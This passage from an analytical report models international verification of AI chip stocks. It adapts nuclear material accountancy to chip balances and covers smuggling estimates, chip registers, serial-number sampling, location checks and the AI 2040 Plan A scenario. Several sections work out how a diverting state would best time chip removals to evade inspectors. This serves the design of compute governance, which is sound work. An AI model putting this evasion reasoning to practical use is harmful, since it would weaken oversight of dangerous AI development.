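| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, total through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

For 2024, the two estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were H100s and H200s. Epoch AI took much of its gray-market model from CNAS, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

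Both estimates cover chips moved into China in violation of US rules. They leave out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which is generally legal. They also don't show how many of the chips still work, who has them now, or whether the Chinese government knows where they are. Most importantly, China has declared no stock of chips, so the estimates don't measure removals from one. Their intervals therefore can't serve as the σ of an inventory difference. The intervals mostly reflect ignorance about undiscovered smuggling, and that ignorance wouldn't average out over a series of yearly balances.

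These estimates do show how poorly an outsider could check an opening declaration. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Adding the estimated number of smuggled chips brings the total to between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.6 million, an inspector with only these estimates could not tell whether the declaration was complete or a million short.

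In the accounts of the country that the chips left, however, smuggling is a removal that a balance can reveal. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's survey of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The inventory difference is about 50,000 chips, or about 37% of the imports. Counting errors can hardly explain so large a gap, but chips in storage, in transit or at sites outside the survey might. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of the unaccounted-for chips went to China.

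### Proposals for declaring, counting and locating chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare every set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Authorities should start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

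This timetable complicates the first balances because late registrations look like gains. If owners register 3,000 old chips in the second year while 2,500 others disappear, the totals show a gain of 500. The inspector therefore needs a separate entry for newly registered chips. The inspector also needs an entry for chips that data centers sell to owners below the 16-chip threshold, since these sales legally move chips out of the declared stock.

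A chip register would provide these entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accountancy. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a register in which owners must report possession, transfer and decommissioning. New chips are the easiest to register because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. They propose tracking chips from those factories to the data center.

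For the count, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check serial numbers on site and confirm that the equipment works, citing a 2026 US indictment that alleges a staged inspection. Serial numbers make a count exact only if the inspector can trust that each number belongs to the chip it is attached to, so the diverter can partly influence the closing count too.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that, instead of visiting, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Statistically, this is the same sampling test as before. Their third option is to locate chips remotely. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay before the answer arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server. Nvidia is developing such a system.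 The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

Location checks could replace the yearly balance with almost continuous data, but they bring back a kind of measurement error. They work only for chips that are installed and connected to a network. A chip that doesn't respond may have left the country, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a warehouse. The inspector must again decide how many unresponsive chips justify an alarm.

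### Chips that nobody declared

A material balance can reveal the removal of declared chips, but not the existence of chips missing from both the books and the count. Suppose a state owns 1.2 million chips, declares a million, and keeps the other 200,000 at undeclared sites. The books show an opening stock of a million and the inspectors count a million, so the inventory difference is zero. It stays zero every year, however accurate the count and however strict the alarm threshold.

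Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate verifying what a state declares about its large-scale use of AI chips from verifying that there is no undeclared use. To find hidden data centers, they rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson from Iraq, where the IAEA's reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program. For declared sites, the 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes comparing a site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Excess use would suggest undeclared chips in the same building, but the method can't detect chips in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

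It is uncertain how large a hidden site could be and still go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below this size. With deliberate concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Much smaller sites could still matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Their draft prohibits training runs above that size.

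A balance for the whole world would partly avoid this limit. If the factories' output is known, the inspector can subtract all declared stocks and all verified retirements, and the remaining chips must be somewhere. The million or so chips without a known owner are a rough version of such a remainder. A remainder would show that somebody had failed to declare chips, but not which state.

For a single state, the inspector can replace the declared opening stock with an independent estimate from sales records. An omission from the declaration then counts as a removal in the first period, and the formula for the diverter's best plan applies again. Suppose the standard deviation is 100,000 chips for this estimate and 5,000 for each year's flows, and the closing count is exact. Over four years, 99% of the diversion then falls in the first period, by the row sums of the covariance matrix. The state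 would do best to leave the chips out of its first declaration and remove almost nothing afterwards.

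## What do the models predict for a state removing chips year by year?

The state should make a larger share of its removals after its first declaration if the inspector has a better estimate of the opening stock. In the following example, the state has about a million chips and the inspector again uses an independent estimate, so chips missing from the first declaration count as removed in year 1. The numbers are illustrative.

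### Five years of chip balances

The errors in the table are standard deviations in thousands of chips, and all of them are independent.

| Year | Error in opening stock | Error in flows | Error in closing count | Row sum | Share | Removed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 416 | 53% | 31.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 36 | 5% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 64 | 8% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 13% | 7.6 |
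| 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 169 | 22% | 12.9 |

The row sums are 20² + 4² for year 1, the flow variance alone for years 2 to 4, and 12² + 5² for year 5. They add up to 785, so the sum of the five inventory differences has a standard deviation of √785, or about 28,000 chips. With α at 5%, the inspector raises an alarm if more than 46,000 chips seem to be missing. The detection probability is 69% for a total removal of 60,000 chips and 97% for 100,000.

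The state removes more chips in years when the inspector is less certain of the accounts. More than half of the removals fall in year 1 because the opening stock is the least certain figure. The yearly share then rises from year 2 onward because the state's trade in chips grows and the flows become harder to track. Without this growth, if the flow error stayed at 8,000 chips every year, about 9% of the removals would fall in each of years 2, 3 and 4, and 12% in year 5.

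The next table shows why the state spreads out its removals. Each plan removes 60,000 chips, and the last column assumes an inspector who knows the plan and uses the best test against it.

| Plan | Cumulative test | Best test against this plan |
|---|---|---|
| 53%, 5%, 8%, 13%, 22% | 69% | 69% |
| Everything in year 1 | 69% | 89% |
| 12,000 chips every year | 69% | 86% |
| Everything in year 5 | 69% | 99.7% |

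Of the improvements compared here, a better opening estimate helps the inspector most. Reducing its error from 20,000 to 5,000 chips raises the detection probability from 69% to 91%. Halving all five flow errors raises it only to 84%, and making every count from the end of year 1 onward exact raises it only to 70%. With the better opening estimate, the state would also time its removals differently, taking only 10% of its total in year 1 and 41% in year 5.

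Assuming independent errors can overstate the inspector's chance of detecting a diversion. If the accounts also contain a shared error with a standard deviation of 3,000 chips a year, such as one from a wrong failure rate, the probability of detecting the removal of 60,000 chips falls from 69% to 60%.

### When later chips are worth less

The original theorem counts every item equally, whichever period it is removed in. This is reasonable for plutonium, which changes little over a few years, but a chip taken in year 5 gives the state four fewer years of work than one taken in year 1, and by then its rivals own faster chips. Suppose each year's delay lowers a chip's value to the state by 20%. Relative to a chip taken in year 1, the values are w = (1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, 0.4096). The state now wants a total value W, which any plan m with w′m = W provides.

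The following extension of the theorem is original here and does not come from the safeguards literature:

- Inspector: raise an alarm if w′x > √(w′Σw) · U(1−α)
- Diverter: m = W · Σw / (w′Σw)
- Detection probability: Φ(W/√(w′Σw) − U(1−α))

The inspector multiplies each year's difference by that year's chip value and adds the results. The proof is the same as before, with w in place of the column of ones. The weighted sum has mean W under every plan worth W, and the best test against the diverter's plan weights the differences by Σ⁻¹m, which is proportional to w. If all the values are 1, the formulas reduce to those of the original theorem.

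The solution is valid only if no entry of Σw is negative. Let each year's delay leave a fraction δ of a chip's value, and let s be the variance of each yearly count. The removal in a middle year i is then proportional to

wi · (fi − s(1−δ)²/δ)

where fi is the flow variance. With δ = 0.8 and s = 25, the flow variance has to be at least 1.25, and here the smallest one in a middle year is 36. With poor counts and very precise flows the formula could prescribe negative removals, and the state would take nothing in those years.

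For a total value of 60,000 first-year chips, the plan is:

| Year | Value of a chip | Chips removed | Share of all chips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 48,400 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3,200 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 4,600 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 5,800 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 7,700 | 11% |

The state removes about 70,000 chips, and the detection probability rises from 69% to 84%. In the example with constant values, the state could make a fifth of its removals in year 5, when large errors made them harder to detect. Now it would have to remove almost two and a half chips in year 5 to match the value of one chip removed in year 1. If chips lose half their value every year, 91% of the removals fall in year 1 and the detection probability is 89%.

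The inspector gets this improvement only by knowing how fast chips lose value for the state. With the ordinary cumulative test, which weights all years equally, the inspector still detects 60,000 chips taken in year 1 with a probability of 69%, and any later plan of equal value requires more chips, which makes detection more likely. If the inspector uses the falling weights but the chips keep their full value, the state can take all 60,000 in year 5, when a missing chip counts for only 0.41, and the detection probability drops to 28%. Equal weights are therefore safer for an inspector who is unsure, even though this means forgoing a possible gain of 15 percentage points.

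### Reasons to wait

If the inspector values early detection, the state has a reason to remove chips in later years, as in the two-period game. Suppose the inspector tests the first year's difference separately, with a false alarm probability of 1%, and applies the cumulative test after year 5, with a false alarm probability of 4%. The first test raises an alarm if about 49,000 or more chips seem to be missing. The next table compares three plans that are each worth as much to the state as 60,000 chips removed in the first year, if a chip's value falls by 20% a year.

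| Plan | Chips removed | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 in year 1 | 60,000 | 79% |
| 40,000 in year 1 and 25,000 in year 2 | 65,000 | 73% |
| 75,000 in year 2 | 75,000 | 82% |

Waiting for year 2 avoids the early test, but the state must remove 15,000 more chips to get the same value, and the final test is then more likely to detect the loss. Postponing part of the removal is better for the state than postponing all or none of it. This inspector hasn't chosen the best pair of tests, so the numbers indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

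A state can also gain by waiting because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given project needs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. In a reply to a critic, the AI Futures Project imagined a hidden project whose algorithms had improved by "an OOM or two" (a factor of ten or a hundred) over about ten years. The number of chips needed would then fall by 21% or 37% a year. The following table starts from an illustrative need of 100,000 chips and applies the five-year cumulative test with α at 5%.

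| Project starts in year | Chips needed, tenfold improvement | Detection | Chips needed, hundredfold improvement | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 97% | 100,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 79,000 | 88% | 63,000 | 73% |
| 3 | 63,000 | 73% | 40,000 | 41% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 56% | 25,000 | 23% |
| 5 | 40,000 | 41% | 16,000 | 14% |

The large advantage of waiting applies to starting the project, not necessarily to removing the chips. A state that plans to use 40,000 chips in year 5 can take more than half of them in year 1, when the accounts are least certain, and store them. It has a better reason to postpone removals if it doesn't know how fast algorithms will improve, because removing chips it turns out not to need adds to the risk of an alarm.

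### The estimates in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Its supplement on covert AI projects considers a competent Chinese diversion that begins one year before the agreement and faces competent American countermeasures. It estimates that China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power when the agreement starts, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, not accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

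According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), most chips are in data centers that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten also reports the project's calculation that a state with the remaining 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

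A member of the Plan A team gave further results in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate. A hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. The chance that it would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being discovered is around 10%. The team estimates a chance of about 50% that the agreement itself will dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

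The range of 0.1% to 1.4% describes the hidden stock at the start of the agreement, not the rate at which a state might remove declared chips in later years. For those years, Plan A relies on moving declared chips to data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect, while other auditors check that factories send all new chips there too. In the five-year model, too, the opening stock deserves the most attention, especially when chips lose value quickly. But the model predicts that removals will shift to later years once investigators have traced the opening stock well. Audits of later flows therefore become more important if Plan A's tracing is as successful as the project hopes.

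Requiring "unambiguous evidence" also affects how much a state can take. In the accountancy model, a government that acts only on such evidence has chosen a very low α. In the five-year example, lowering α from 5% to 0.1% reduces the inspector's chance of detecting a removal of 60,000 chips from 69% to 17%. At the lower α, the inspector has a 68% chance of detecting a removal of 100,000 chips. The project's interval and these probabilities measure different things, but both depend on how much doubt the inspecting government will accept before it acts.

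Most of the debate about hidden projects concerns algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's release post argued that researchers might discover and publish a learning method efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restricting giant data centers would then not be enough. Others replied that Plan A makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, most of which depends on large amounts of computing power anyway. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey, someone answering a similar objection pointed out that researchers have long been able to think about brain-like designs but have not succeeded.

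This evidence makes a sudden breakthrough less likely, but the table on algorithms shows that steady improvement could still weaken the accounts. Plan A tries to slow that improvement partly by making all AI research public, which removes some of the commercial reward for new methods. According to a podcast host who had interviewed Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, Dean conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because it is hard to judge whether a new technique is dangerous, and was more confident that they could control chips and factories. The two halves of the table differ by that factor. Slowing progress this much would raise the probability of detecting a project that starts in year 5 from 14% to 41%, which is still low.

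A commenter also suggested that most chips probably break after about five years, so a hidden project would run short unless it found new ones. If so, a state that took 60,000 chips in year 1 would need about 12,000 replacements in each of the next four years, bringing the total to 108,000 and the detection probability to almost 99%. But measured replacement rates were below 1% a year in the Delta computing system and the second-hand V100 cluster, so such rapid losses are unlikely, at least over the first several years.

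*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A gives the two governments no agreed procedure for settling disputes after an alarm, short of destroying each other's data centers. It argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show clearly that missiles are in the air, whereas with AI the signal would be the judgment of experts who often disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but considered openness combined with mutual vulnerability a significant improvement on the present situation.

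The objection is serious for a chip balance because 50,000 missing chips would usually be ambiguous evidence. A state may reasonably doubt that its rival would destroy data centers over such a shortfall when the rival's own would be destroyed in return. The state then expects a much smaller penalty than the one in the agreement, so the inspector needs a higher detection probability to deter it. Milder responses to an alarm, such as a recount or an inspection of the sites involved, would be easier to believe.

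### How many chips are enough?

Nuclear safeguards have a technical basis for the critical amount of plutonium, the significant quantity of 8 kg. Chips have no such figure, and how many hidden chips matter depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. The AI Futures Project argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the declared data centers would keep growing. After a complete shutdown of AI development, the same 100,000 chips might bring a large advantage.

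The exchange began with a proposal to destroy most chips and the factories that make them. Its author was less afraid of hidden projects, expecting a chance of over 70% that spies would uncover one and that other countries would then bomb it. At a 70% chance of discovery, a state is indifferent between complying and diverting when the penalty is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of what it would gain from success, and a larger penalty deters it. The critic also thought that the United States and China might both fear AI too much to try. Another commenter answered that each would still gain power from having a stronger AI than its rival. If they considered AI very dangerous, the commenter argued, they would agree on a lower limit but still have a reason to exceed it.

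The next table gives detection probabilities for several possible critical amounts, using the cumulative test with α at 5% and counting each chip as one H100-equivalent. The last column is for a state with 20 million chips (a tenth of the scenario's world total for 2029) and every error twenty times as large.

| Amount removed | Why it might be critical | Detection, 1 million chips | Detection, 20 million chips |
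|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Completes a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | Near the size that satellites can usually find | 10% | 5.2% |
| 100,000 | Minor under Plan A, perhaps decisive after a shutdown | 97% | 7% |
| 500,000 | Size of the hidden Chinese project in one branch of the scenario | Almost 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 million | Median estimate for a diversion before the agreement | More than the stock | 85% |

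A balance of totals cannot protect against the removal of 1,000 chips from either state. For larger amounts, the result depends on the size of the declared stock. If the stock grows while the critical amount and the relative errors stay the same, the accounts gradually stop being useful. Under Plan A the critical amount probably grows too, since a hidden project has to compete with legal ones, but better algorithms reduce it.

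Uncertainty about the critical amount does not change the threshold of the cumulative test or the share of the total that the state removes each year, but it matters for deciding whether the resulting protection is good enough.

There may also be no critical amount, because each additional chip makes a project somewhat faster. The state then has to choose the total as well as the timing. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of undetected chips to the state is proportional to their number, with 60,000 chips worth 1, and that an alarm removes this gain and leaves the state with a loss of 1. In the five-year example with constant chip values, the state's best total is then about 22,000 chips, with a 20% probability of detection. If the loss from an alarm exceeds about 4.3, the state does best to take nothing. Without a critical amount, the model thus predicts smaller thefts that are harder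 to detect, but that a moderately severe penalty can prevent entirely.

### Several agencies removing chips separately

The models treat the state as a single player who knows the whole plan. In practice, an army, an intelligence service and a state-owned company might each remove chips without telling the others. Suppose each takes 30,000 chips over the five years. Each would calculate a 28% chance of detection for its own removal, but the inspector would have a 94% chance of detecting the combined removal of 90,000.

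The agencies would still time their removals correctly, because if each agency follows the best yearly shares, the combined removals follow them too. They would misjudge only how much the state as a whole can safely take.

This makes diversion easier to detect but harder to deter. The penalty falls on the state, while the benefit may go mainly to one agency that expects others to suffer the consequences. A government that has decided to comply could also face a justified alarm over chips it didn't know were missing. It might prefer to run its own balance for each agency before the foreign inspector finds the gap. Separate balances would show which agency had lost chips, though testing each one separately would be less likely to detect a loss than testing their sum.

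### When inspectors check serial numbers

The five-year example compares totals, but inspectors with a register of serial numbers can do much better by drawing a random sample from it every year and asking to see those chips. The next table applies this method to the removal of 60,000 registered chips from a stock that stays at a million. It assumes the owners cannot explain a missing chip.

| When the chips leave | 10 chips sampled each year | 100 chips sampled each year |
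|---|---|---|
| All in year 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 12,000 each year | 84% | Almost 100% |
| All in year 5 | 46% | 99.8% |

Sampling only ten chips a year reverses the prediction about timing, so the state should wait. A chip removed in year 1 is missing at five yearly checks, while one removed in year 5 is missing at only one. In a balance of totals, a removal also leaves a permanent gap, but inspectors apply the cumulative test to that gap only once, so removing a chip early doesn't make detection more likely.

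If inspectors check a hundred chips a year, the state has almost no chance of removing 60,000 registered chips undetected at any time. Detecting smaller removals requires larger samples. Inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips in a single year for a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing.

Sampling cannot find a chip that was never in the register. If inspectors also register all new chips at the factory, the state's main remaining opportunity is the first declaration, and its removals should be even more concentrated there than in the five-year plan. Once the state can no longer spread its removals over later years, the inspector can use the whole false alarm budget on the first year's difference, which has a standard deviation of 21,000 chips. Serial numbers therefore raise the probability of detecting the omission of 60,000 chips from 69% to 89%, even though the omitted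 chips have no serial numbers on record.

A state can still remove chips by falsely reporting them as retired if the inspector accepts the reports without seeing the chips. It would remove the most when owners were replacing old equipment with a new generation, because an extra 10,000 retirements attract less attention in a year with 200,000 than in a year with 20,000. The five-year plan, with its steadily growing errors, doesn't capture this pattern.

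### Evidence from outside the accounts

The IAEA draws its conclusions about a state from the state's reports, its own inspections and other information, including open sources and information volunteered by other governments. Much of what outsiders know about missing AI chips also comes from this third category. Epoch AI describes a US indictment that accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary company for shipment to China. At the price implied by Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, that would be roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

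Outside evidence accumulates for as long as a hidden project exists, which gives the state a reason to remove chips late. The critic's 70% chance of discovery by spies, spread evenly over ten years, is about 11% a year. If this risk is independent of the accounts and begins when the chips leave, the combined probability of detection over five years is 83% for 60,000 chips taken at the start of year 1 and 73% for the same number taken in year 5. This 10-point difference is smaller than the loss in value from waiting four years if chips lose 20% a year, so a state that needs computing power soon would still act early, though one that only wants a reserve might wait.

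A tip from an informer can also change how the inspector should read the accounts. Suppose such a tip is ten times as likely if the state has removed 60,000 chips as it is if the state is honest. The inspector can then act when the likelihood ratio from the accounts is a tenth of what would otherwise be needed. In the five-year example, this lowers the alarm threshold by V · ln(10)/M, or about 30,000 chips, from 46,000 to 16,000. The detection probability rises from 69% to 94%. An honest state named in such a tip would face a false alarm 28% of the time, but most honest states would never be named in one.

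The tenfold ratio depends on the informer having no stake in the result. A rival government that wants the agreement to fail could supply reports whether or not any chips are missing, and such reports should not change the threshold.
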